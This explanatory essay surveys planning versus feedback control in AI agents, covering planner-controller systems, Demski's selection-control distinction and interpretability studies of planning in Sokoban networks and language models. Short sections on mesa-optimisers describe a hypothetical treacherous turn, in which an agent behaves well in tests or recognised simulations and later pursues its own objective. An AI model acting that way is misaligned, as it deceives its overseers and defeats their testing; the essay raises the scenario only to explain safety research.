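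They tested the system on seven tasks. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o directing a controller with GPT-4o choosing every action itself, and with the controller acting without instructions. Each task has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Planner and controller | Planner alone | Controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari video games | 891 | 670 | 809 |
| Crafter | 14.1 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
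| Finding goals in 3D mazes | 76 | 56 | 67 |
| Finding a diamond in Minecraft | 11.7 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Overcooked | 193.2 | 180.4 | 170.2 |
| Pico Park, a group puzzle game | 70.1 | 50.3 | 30.7 |
| MindCraft, group tasks in Minecraft | 70.2 | 50.2 | 40.0 |

The combination did best on every task. The controller alone beat the planner alone on the first three tasks. The planner alone did better on the diamond task, which takes a long series of steps, and in the three multiplayer games. In those games, however, the planners could send each other messages, which the controllers couldn't read, so some of the planner's advantage may come from communication rather than from looking ahead.

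Another comparison shows that the controller has to learn what the instructions mean. During training, a language model labeled stretches of the controller's own play with instructions that would have led to them. The controller then learned to repeat each stretch when given its instruction. With the same planner, this controller scored 11.1 on the diamond task, compared with 8.3 for one trained with random strings of text and 8.2 for one trained without instructions.

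In three of the games, people judged whether the controller followed 200 new instructions from each of three planners. It followed between 86% and 97% of them. The most common failures came from vague instructions such as "explore a bit more". In Baranski and Tani's terms, such instructions give the controller no clear target, so it can't detect when it has succeeded.

Most of the remaining mistakes in Overcooked came from the planners. Tang and colleagues examined 100 failures and found that the two players had received almost the same subtask in 96 of them. The controller had failed to follow its instruction in only three.

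Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, divides the work in a similar way in physical robots. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, examines the scene, breaks the task into steps and passes them in ordinary language to an action model that moves the robot. If someone asks the robot to sort rubbish by local rules, the reasoning model can look up the rules on the web, and the action model picks up each object and drops it into a bin. The lower layer does some reasoning too, since the action model can write out short thoughts about what comes next before it moves the robot.

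### What the planner adds

Acting without a planner can go wrong in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather minerals, build bases and command armies in real time. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model called JEV, with a median response time of about 0.4 seconds, to choose each action from a list.

JEV first played alone against a weak opponent. After 20 minutes it had not won and still had only one base. A second base costs 400 minerals, and the program offered JEV only actions it could afford. JEV kept buying cheaper things, so its recorded balance never rose above 335 and the option to build a base never appeared. To get the base, it would have had to save minerals by turning down purchases that were useful at the time.

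Ma and colleagues then added OpenAI's GPT-6 as a planner. GPT-6 took a median of 27.6 seconds to respond, and JEV kept playing during that time. In one game, GPT-6 planned a second base after about a minute and a half, and the program then held back spending on less important things. When the balance reached 400 minerals, JEV ordered the base within half a second.

The combined system won all four games against the three strongest non-cheating levels of the game's built-in opponent. It lost a fifth game against an opponent with an unfair view of the map. A winning game used about 730 responses from JEV and 16 from GPT-6, but GPT-6 accounted for 96% of the $3.71 cost.

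Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the planner's contribution. JEV played only one full game alone, against a different opponent, and after that game they improved the descriptions of the options and the way the program carried them out. The rule that held back spending was also ordinary code, so a programmer might have obtained some of the benefit without GPT-6 by telling the program to save for a second base. As a better test, they suggest playing the same games with the same program and switching only the planner on or off.

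The planner helped less in small battles, where success depends on moving individual soldiers well. The average share of enemies eliminated rose from 16.5% to 37.7%, but wins rose only from 3 to 7 out of 105. One reason was poor control. Units kept attacking in 794 of the 930 decisions where their weapon was recharging, an enemy was close, and they had room to step back.

A planner can also make an agent worse. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PLAN-AND-ACT*, tested a planner and an executor, both language models, on 165 tasks on websites. The planner writes steps such as "Navigate to the Contributors section", and the executor turns them into clicks and typing. These are the results for an executor trained on such tasks:

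| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 23.6% |
| Trained, one plan at the start | 43.6% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 53.9% |
| The same, with written reasoning before plans and actions | 57.6% |

The untrained planner had not learned how these websites worked, and its plans apparently misled the executor, which did better without them. With a trained planner, the system completed about 11 more tasks than the executor alone. This comparison is also imperfect, because the executor used alone had been trained to work without plans.

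Making a new plan after every action added another ten percentage points. If the task is to follow the main contributor to a software project, the planner can't name that person in the first plan because it hasn't seen the list of contributors. Once the executor opens the list, the planner can put the name into the next plan. The new plan uses the fresh observation and also records what the agent has found. The planner also had extra training for replanning, so we can't attribute the whole gain to fresh observations.

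Running a planner also takes a lot of computation, so much of the benefit of a second layer may come from reducing it. *SPIKE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks in a farming game. A strategic controller reasons carefully and proposes the next few steps, while a reactive controller carries them out with less computation. The program returns to the strategic controller after four reactive steps, or sooner if the screen changes suddenly, progress stalls or an action fails. The reactive controller can make small corrections, such as walking round an obstacle, but it can't change the current subgoal.

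With the same memory system, the two controllers together completed 18.0% of the tasks, the strategic controller alone 16.3%, and the reactive controller alone 10.3%. The combination's lead over the strategic controller is no larger than the usual variation between runs, but it used 45% less text. With a simpler memory, the combination completed 12.3% of the tasks and the strategic controller alone 12.7%, and the combination still used about half as much text. Combining the controllers therefore saved a lot of computation, but there is little evidence that it made the agent more successful than careful reasoning at every step.

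In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to separate the effects of planning from those of feedback. They studied language models that repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics chips to make them faster. If researchers remove the planner and start again, a small early difference can lead to completely different programs later. Chong and colleagues therefore saved the programs from each round and asked a model to improve the same ones under four conditions, with or without a separate written plan and with or without feedback from tools that find errors and measure speed.

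Let v be the success rate under each condition, with P for planning and F for feedback. They calculated the contribution of planning as the average of its effects without and with feedback:

φ(P) = ½ [v(P) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(P and F) − v(F)].

They also calculated how far the effect of planning depends on feedback:

σ = v(P and F) − v(P) − v(F) + v(neither).

In one round with the model DeepSeek-R1, φ(P) was only 0.012 and σ was 0.497. Together, these values imply that a plan lowered the success rate by about 24 percentage points when there was no feedback and raised it by about 26 when there was. φ(P) is close to zero because it averages these two opposite effects.

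Chong and colleagues conclude that planning helps only when it uses relevant feedback, and that planning contributes more than feedback does. Their values for individual rounds are less consistent: for Qwen3-235B, σ was negative in three of eight rounds. A simple average over all eight rounds implies that planning without feedback raised this model's success rate by about 7 percentage points, and that feedback contributed slightly more than planning.

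Two further tests support the claim that the feedback has to be relevant. When Chong and colleagues based plans on feedback about a different program, all the models did worse. When they replaced the plans with empty text of the same length, mainly the weaker models did worse. The stronger models may have worked out what to do while writing the code.

Weaker models also improved when they received plans written by stronger ones, especially when both models came from the same family. A plan can therefore help a model that couldn't have written it, although the two models may need to describe things in similar ways.

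### One model in both roles

The planner and the controller can be the same model with different instructions. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model in every role to play a game like *Civilization*, in which players build up a country over hundreds of turns. A planner writes separate plans for areas such as cities and armies, and six specialist controllers choose the actions. The system reviews its goals every six turns, or immediately if enemy soldiers appear near a city.

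The separate plans keep an emergency in one area from disrupting work in the others. If an army approaches, the planner can change the military plan and leave the order to build a granary in place. Jin and colleagues found that agents with a single plan tended to spend too much on soldiers and too little on their cities. Their system had the highest average score of the six they compared, and its clearest advantage was in developing cities. It also received descriptions of the map that the others lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate plans helped.

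Many current language-model agents use one model and one continuous text for both planning and control. Suppose someone asks such an agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date. It writes a short plan: reproduce the fault, find the responsible code, change it and run the tests. It then runs the program, and the output is added to the text it reads next. If tests still fail after the change, the agent reads the error messages, revises the plan and tries again. This approach is often called ReAct, after an early system that alternated reasoning with actions.

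The list of steps is a plan, and the repeated testing is a feedback loop in which failed tests are the error. The model doesn't pass instructions to a separate controller, so it avoids the errors that a handover can introduce. But it has to generate text before each action, which can take seconds. This delay is acceptable for software, because the files usually don't change in the meantime, but a robot catching a falling cup would also need a faster control layer.

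The evaluation organisation METR measures such agents by their time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes it in half of its attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported a horizon of about one hour for the best public model at the time, on tasks that mostly involved software, and estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Newer models can complete much longer tasks.

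An agent with a one-hour horizon may finish much sooner than a person would, and it doesn't necessarily make one plan and follow it to the end. In software tasks, an agent can often run a test within seconds and undo a change that made things worse, so it gets far more feedback than someone planning a bridge or a career. The horizon also doesn't distinguish an agent that plans well from one that makes many mistakes and corrects them.

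## Selection and control: telling whether an agent plans

Before we can tell whether an agent plans or only corrects its mistakes, we need to describe the difference in a way that applies to missiles, plants and chess programs.

### Many options or a single path

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divided optimisation into two kinds. A selection process tries or evaluates many options and outputs one. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, in which a program builds a candidate solution, scores it and repeats this many times. The program can build any candidate at any time, and only the final output matters. A control process steers along the single path it takes. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only once, and each turn affects where it can go next.

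Selection and control also differ in how easily we can measure their success. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. This measure is easy to apply to a program that scores 1,000 bridge designs and outputs the best, because the program has hit a target of one in a thousand. For the missile, we have to decide which other flights to compare it with. A hit is very rare among randomly steered flights but may be common among those of other guided missiles.

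Demski's examples show how measuring, modelling and searching can come apart:

| System | Corrects itself from measurements? | Has a model? | Compares options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Perhaps, of the target's position | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes, after each move by the opponent | Yes | Yes |

A missile with a model of its target could still get its steering commands from a formula, without comparing routes. A chess program is a control process, because each move it plays is final and affects the rest of the game. It also contains a selection process, because it examines many possible moves before playing one. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats, since they achieve complicated results without any obvious record of a target.

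Demski looked for an exact criterion to separate selection from control, but found counterexamples to each one he tried. One candidate was perfect feedback, since a selection process can often score any option exactly, while the result of a missile's flight isn't known until it's too late to correct it. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and many selection processes get poor feedback. Chess programs, for example, estimate a move's value by searching some of the continuations, because calculating its true value would take too much computation.

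Another possible way to distinguish selection from control was whether choices affect later choices. Scoring one bridge design doesn't make the next design any better or worse, whereas a missile that turns left gives up some routes to the right. The counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, yet Demski counts the problem as control because the gambler wins or loses something on every pull. If the casino allowed a thousand free pulls before a single paid one, the free pulls would be a selection process.

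Demski preferred a criterion based on whether only the final result matters, as in an offline algorithm, or every result along the way matters, as in an online algorithm. A company can train a neural network in private through millions of poor versions, but would hesitate to do so on a live website, where customers would encounter them. This criterion classifies the gambler correctly but, in Demski's view, misclassifies evolution, because natural selection is clearly a selection process even though it works on living organisms in a changing world.

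Demski remained unsure and suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system. For example, we can judge a chess program from outside, by its results in real games, or from inside, by how well it searches. Whether an agent compares options before it acts depends on how the agent works internally.

### Loops within loops

According to Demski, the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. We then have to judge the search by whether it finds an option that scores highly in the model, and the agent by whether that option works in the world. On the earlier grid, the planner found a shortest route in its model, but the agent got stuck because the real wall was higher, so selection succeeded while control failed. Demski thinks that treating these as a single measure of success confuses the map with the territory.

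Search and control can also be nested in other ways. Engineers may find a good controller by searching, as when they train a robot's neural network in a simulation. And a search program needs some control of its own, because each evaluation uses computing time that it can't recover, so it has to choose well what to evaluate next.

Alex Flint's essay *feedback is central to agency* describes a planner's search as a feedback loop. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres a second and has to stop within 20 metres. Its planner starts with a plan to brake at 2 m/s², and its model predicts that the car will stop after 25 metres, which is 5 metres too far. The planner adds 0.05 m/s² for each metre of predicted error. The braking rate rises to 2.25 and then 2.36, and the predicted distance falls to 22.2 and then 21.2 metres. The planner can continue until the predicted error is negligible,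 before the car starts braking.

The car then starts to brake and replans from new measurements, as in model predictive control. Flint calls this a two-level adaptive system. The inner loop reduces an error in the model, and the outer loop reduces an error on the road. A planner can therefore use feedback to improve a plan before carrying it out.

One difficulty Flint describes with such systems is that other drivers react to the car, so its simulation has to predict a world that will depend on the simulation's own result. A system can also adapt without an inner search. A tree grows less on a shaded side, replaces a lost limb and shifts its roots when its water source moves, though as far as anyone knows it doesn't search through options.

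The researcher Oliver Sourbut describes both reacting and planning as decisions in which a system proposes candidates, promotes or demotes them by some criterion, and acts on the result. If the system only ever has one candidate, Sourbut calls the decision a reaction. If the action leaves the system able to decide again, the decisions repeat, and Sourbut calls this control. A thermostat is therefore a reactive controller, while a chess program, which compares candidate moves, is a deliberative one.

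This scheme is so broad that it fits even a rock, which can be described as always proposing to do what a rock would do. Sourbut accepts this. The scheme is still useful because it specifies what we would have to find inside an agent to show that it deliberates, namely at least two candidates and a process that favours one of them. It also draws attention to the proposals, since a chess program that never proposes the winning move can't choose it, no matter how well it evaluates the others.

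In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether the outermost loop in a person's life is selection or control. The head of a company can steer it by small corrections, but a school student who wants that job is too far from it to get there that way and must first select a plan. This suggests that selection forms the outer loop and control the inner one. But according to Ngo, people get their criteria for selecting from an identity, such as "I'm a good person". They keep adjusting their lives to maintain that identity, and choose goals and plans that fit it. The outermost loop would then be control.

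One commenter objected that the student's choice is already control in Demski's sense, because the student can have only one career. Selection would be more like a dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and enters a competition with the coach's favorite. The objection is right about the student's life as a whole, which happens once, but a student who imagines and compares several careers is also running a selection process in a model, as a chess program does before a move. Ngo's claim about identity, which he presents as a musing, is harder to assess. It would need evidence that people correct departures from a self-image the way a thermostat corrects departures from a temperature.

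### Why the difference matters for AI safety

Demski wrote in response to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training a neural network is a search through possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds may also search, for example through possible plans, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its programmers used in training.

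In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both goals earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, however, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This sensibly excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle only because its designer did the searching. Demski points out that it also excludes capable controllers such as guided missiles and plants. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote. They assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

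Demski suggests that planners and controllers might fail in different ways. An agent that plans might behave well in tests to earn more freedom, then use that freedom to pursue its own objective. Safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. A controller without search could also do great damage by pursuing the wrong target, but it wouldn't plan such a turn. For example, a heat-seeking missile that mistakes a flare for its target chases the flare immediately.

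Demski adds that nobody understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident about this. Training could also produce a fixed rule that behaves well only in situations resembling the tests, and testers might miss it just as easily. Still, the suggestion gives developers a reason to find out whether a trained network plans, because good test results are less reassuring if the network could have worked out what the tests were for.

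### Networks that play Sokoban

Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent plans. A commenter on Demski's essay noted that a robot built to think one way can imitate a robot built to think another way. The chess networks that play strongly without explicit search raise the same problem, because they learned from a program that does search.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, accepted this limit and defined planning by its effects. They argued that a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to think. They tested for these effects mainly in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

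Their network ran its internal computation three times before each move. It had no built-in model of the game and no search program, and it learned only from rewards. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new puzzles, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% on puzzles with seven boxes, although it had trained on puzzles with four.

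To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle. The board didn't change, so the agent gained no new information, but its success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles rose by about 5%. A simpler network with memory didn't improve. The delay wouldn't obviously help an agent that had only stored a reaction to each position, so this is better evidence of planning than the high scores. But the extra time might also have helped a network of learned rules of thumb settle on a move.

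To distinguish these explanations, Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the internals of a network of the same type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on the plans.

The researchers began with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than similar classifiers that received only the board, so the network had already done part of the computation needed to predict its own future moves.

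Bush and colleagues drew these predictions as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Sometimes the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps, so its plan was improving during the kind of pause that Guez and colleagues had found helpful.

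A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the network's activity changed the agent's behavior. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then altered the activity for squares on the short route to indicate that the agent would never go there, and the activity for the start of the long route to indicate that it would go that way. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. When they did the same for a box's route, the agent pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of trials. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 28% to 34% of trials for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

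These interventions show that the network used its predictions to choose its moves, but an agent can use a plan without comparing it with others. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy, but no sign that the network searched by giving each plan a value and picking the best. The puzzles on which extra time helped the network were also not the ones where a standard search program examined the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search in this way.

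They also found that the network sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they retrained it in a version of the game where standing still was penalized less than moving, it stood still for more of that time. The network therefore seems to circle to gain time for computing, though an observer could easily mistake the circling for confusion.

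*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, found much of the missing mechanism. It identified parts of the network, called path channels, that each represent movement in one direction. In the "right" channel for boxes, high activity at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some connections in the network extend a route from square to square. Walls produce negative activity, which can spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes from a box remain, the more active one suppresses the other.

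They tested this account in several ways. When they erased what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 41.3%. Doing the same to the 37 channels that don't represent routes lowered it by only 10.5%. When they cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

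This is strong evidence of planning. Before it moves, the network represents possible routes and eliminates some of them. It also contains part of a model of what each push would do. In Sourbut's terms, it proposes several candidates and promotes one.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and conclude that the network is an actual mesa-optimiser. Whether it is one depends on how strictly we read Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. In this network, the activity that represents a route also serves as a rough score for it, and the score doesn't depend on the route's length, even though training penalised every step. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. The network therefore learned something that usually agrees with its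 training objective but isn't the same. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about this kind of mismatch, though here it does no harm.

Sokoban is unusually convenient to study because the network's activity is laid out like the board, so researchers can look up what the network represents at each square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network that played a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

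### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can use rhyme to test whether language models plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to finish a rhyming couplet, both of which can produce the same line. A model that improvises writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, while a model that plans chooses the rhyme first and writes a line that leads to it.

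In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model's features, patterns of activity that correspond to particular words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

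When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also activated features for an unrelated word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and written the line to lead to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan its rhymes.

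In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that only this kind of intervention can show that a language model plans. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. They therefore set two conditions. Something inside the model must cause it to write a particular word later, which they call forward planning. The same thing must also cause the model to prepare for that word, which they call backward planning.

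A model could do forward planning without backward planning. For example, if it reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin", it may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". That representation might cause it to write "Austin" later, but it probably doesn't cause it to write "is", because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Choosing between "a" and "an" can meet both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must write "an" first. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Strengthening the same features corrected many mistakes, even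 in medium-sized models that usually failed.

The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, that model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it did plan forward. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach than the words of its original line did. The models seem to write most of the line before retrieving the rhyme near the end, though the larger ones sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

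The evidence for planning varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared a range of language models and found mechanisms similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, planning increased with model size, so their results for small models probably underestimate planning in larger ones.

How researchers test for a plan also matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in the model where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places that control it. To find the second kind, researchers can record the activity at one place while the model is writing toward a different rhyme, insert it at the same place as the model writes the original line, and check whether the line ends differently.

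### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed. They begin with a behavioural definition, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues the goal as well as possible. If a mouse in a maze keeps moving towards cheese, this assumption predicts its movements well.

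If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for reaching it, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one that wants cheese. Even when there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and a single run through the maze may fit all three goals. A second mouse makes the goal harder to infer, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing.

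Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't solve the problem. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. For example, a mouse might search only for something yellow, and an observer would have to see the maze to tell that this leads it to cheese.

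They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, the classifier did no better than chance.

The experiment is a good reason not to expect one probe to read the goals of every network, but it doesn't undermine the Sokoban results. Bush and colleagues read the activity of a particular network while it played, then changed its behaviour by altering that activity. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four more networks they had trained separately.

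The argument is also stronger against goals than against plans. An observer has to choose whether to describe the Sokoban network as trying to finish the puzzle or as trying to connect boxes to targets, and both descriptions may predict its moves equally well. The observer's choice matters much less to whether the network represents two routes and suppresses one before moving, because researchers can cut the connection that suppresses one route and see that both remain.

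Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But an agent that planned a treacherous turn would behave well in the simulation if it could tell it was in one.

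## Does an agent with long-term goals need both?

Researchers have shown that some agents plan, but not that they had to, since a different agent might have reached the same goals with stored responses or simple feedback. So whether an agent with complex, long-term goals needs both feedback control and planning depends on what "need" means.

### Three meanings of "need"

An agent can need planning in three senses, from strongest to weakest. Strict need means that no agent could reach the goal without planning, even with unlimited memory and computing power. Need under realistic limits means that no agent with realistic memory and computing power could reach it without planning. Practical need means that planning is the most practical way to build an agent that reaches the goal. The same three senses apply to feedback.

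Suppose a research station in Antarctica has to keep its heating on for ten years. It burns 300 tonnes of fuel a year, its tank holds 500 tonnes, and a ship fills the tank every January with fuel ordered the previous July. If the station waited until the tank was nearly empty, it would probably order too late. A simple rule works if, each July, the station orders 650 tonnes minus the amount in the tank. In a normal year the tank holds 350 tonnes in July, so the station orders 300. By January 200 tonnes are left, and the delivery fills the tank. If a cold autumn leaves only 320 tonnes in July, the station orders 330, and the tank is full again in January.

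The station could follow this rule for ten years without comparing any alternatives. Someone had to calculate the figure of 650, the size of the tank plus six months' use, but only once. Some long-term goals therefore don't require the agent to plan.

Now suppose the station learns that in two years the ship will start coming only every second January. The station would then burn 600 tonnes between deliveries, more than the tank can hold, so ordering more fuel wouldn't be enough. It could order a second tank this July, assemble it when the parts arrive in January, and fill both tanks the January after. The rule can't produce this sequence, but a planner whose model includes building work can.

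An agent with long-term goals doesn't strictly need to plan. For any planner, a table could list what the planner would do after every possible history of observations, and an agent that followed the table would act the same way without planning. As Ginsberg argued in the dispute over universal plans, the table would be far too large to build for most real tasks. The serious arguments for planning therefore concern realistic limits or practical design.

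Measurement is different because no amount of memory or computing power can supply a fact that the agent can't predict. In the house example, no fixed schedule reaches exactly 20°C both with the window open and with it shut. If two situations require different actions and an agent can't foresee which will arise, it must measure something.

However, an agent doesn't have to measure the error. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. After the cow's blood has cooled, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation in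 the result.

But they also described the error-correcting reflex as a reserve, and an agent that has to last for years has good reason to keep one. Nerves in the skin can't detect that the liver is producing less heat than usual, but a temperature sensor in the blood registers the combined effect of every cause. No realistic agent has a sensor and an accurate model for each thing that could go wrong over ten years. These practical limits are the reason to include error correction, though some kind of measurement is often strictly necessary.

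### Acting without a detailed plan

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at it when needed instead of keeping a description of it up to date. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. One behaviour drove it towards tables, which made it more likely that another behaviour would detect a can and turn the robot to face it. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to reach. No part of Herbert stored the sequence "find a table, face a can, reach".

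Herbert could carry out an orderly series of actions without a plan because each action left the robot in a situation that set off the next one. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991) that in many human tasks, such as preparing for a distant danger, predicting what another person will do, or following a new recipe, nothing the person can currently perceive shows what to do. When the Antarctic station has to order its second tank, for instance, the fuel gauge looks normal and the ship is still coming every year.

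Brooks could answer that a robot can use stored information without planning. The July rule prevents a shortage that nobody can perceive in July, because its designer considered the next six months when choosing the figure of 650. Kirsh's examples therefore show that an agent strictly needs information beyond what it currently perceives, but this information could come from memory or from a designer. The examples support planning only where an agent meets so many new problems of this kind that no designer could supply a rule for each.

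Philip Agre and David Chapman objected to treating a plan as a program that an agent simply runs, as many AI researchers had done. Their program Pengi played a video game by choosing its actions based on the situation on the screen. In "What Are Plans For?" (1990), they proposed that people use plans more like advice. If a friend says "turn left at the church", a walker has to work out which building is the church, wait for a gap in the traffic, and find another way if the road is closed.

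This is a good account of how people follow plans, but it doesn't explain how they make them. The friend had to know the streets and choose a route to give useful directions. Someone still has to compare the routes, even if the walker interprets the directions freely.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman similarly argued in "Plans and Situated Actions" (1987) that a plan is a resource for action and doesn't determine what a person does. Someone about to canoe down a series of rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then move right. Once in the water, they respond to the current with practised skill and may abandon the details of the plan. For Suchman, the plan still helps them get into the best position to use their skills.

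That position can decide the outcome. If the left channel is safe and the right one ends in a waterfall, the canoeist must choose before the channels divide, because no amount of skill will bring the canoe back upstream. Suchman's argument counts against treating a plan as a complete explanation of what people do, but not against making one. Like Agre and Chapman's, it is more persuasive about details that an agent can settle later than about early choices that remove later options.

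### Plans for agents with limited time

In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock argued that a rational agent has to select and perform actions, and that it selects them by planning and performs them by carrying out plans. He concluded that being a rational agent essentially means forming plans and acting on them.

This conclusion depends on the premise that agents select actions by planning, which is the point in dispute. An agent with a stored policy looks up its actions instead. Pollock could refuse to call such an agent rational, but then the need for planning would follow from his definition of rationality, not from the agent's goals.

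His description of how people plan is more useful. He pointed out that people never have all the relevant information. Someone who usually feeds a cat by opening a tin may fail if the cat is chasing a mouse or is frightened of the dishwasher. Eating also makes the cat slightly heavier, which matters only if it is sitting on a board about to collapse. Nobody could list every exception in advance, so people look for plans that will probably work and leave many of the details open.

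A plan can leave details open. Someone can plan to fly to Los Angeles before checking the flight times, or plan to do something "this afternoon" rather than at 3:07:13. Someone who plans to make coffee doesn't decide where each foot will go on the way to the kitchen, and they may wait until they reach the machine to decide whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first. Pollock argues that these gaps are good policy, because a loose plan is less likely to conflict with plans that the agent makes later. But the agent has to fill the gaps by observing the world as it acts, and replan if things go wrong. Pollock's planning agent therefore relies on feedback throughout.

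The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that limited agents need settled plans because they can't reconsider everything at every moment, yet they have to coordinate what they do today with what they will do next month and with what other people will do. Suppose someone arranging a trip can choose among five dates, ten hotels and six colleagues to visit, which makes 300 combinations. Once they settle the date, only 60 remain. If they reconsider the date every morning, they face all 300 again, and a colleague who has kept Tuesday free can't rely on them.

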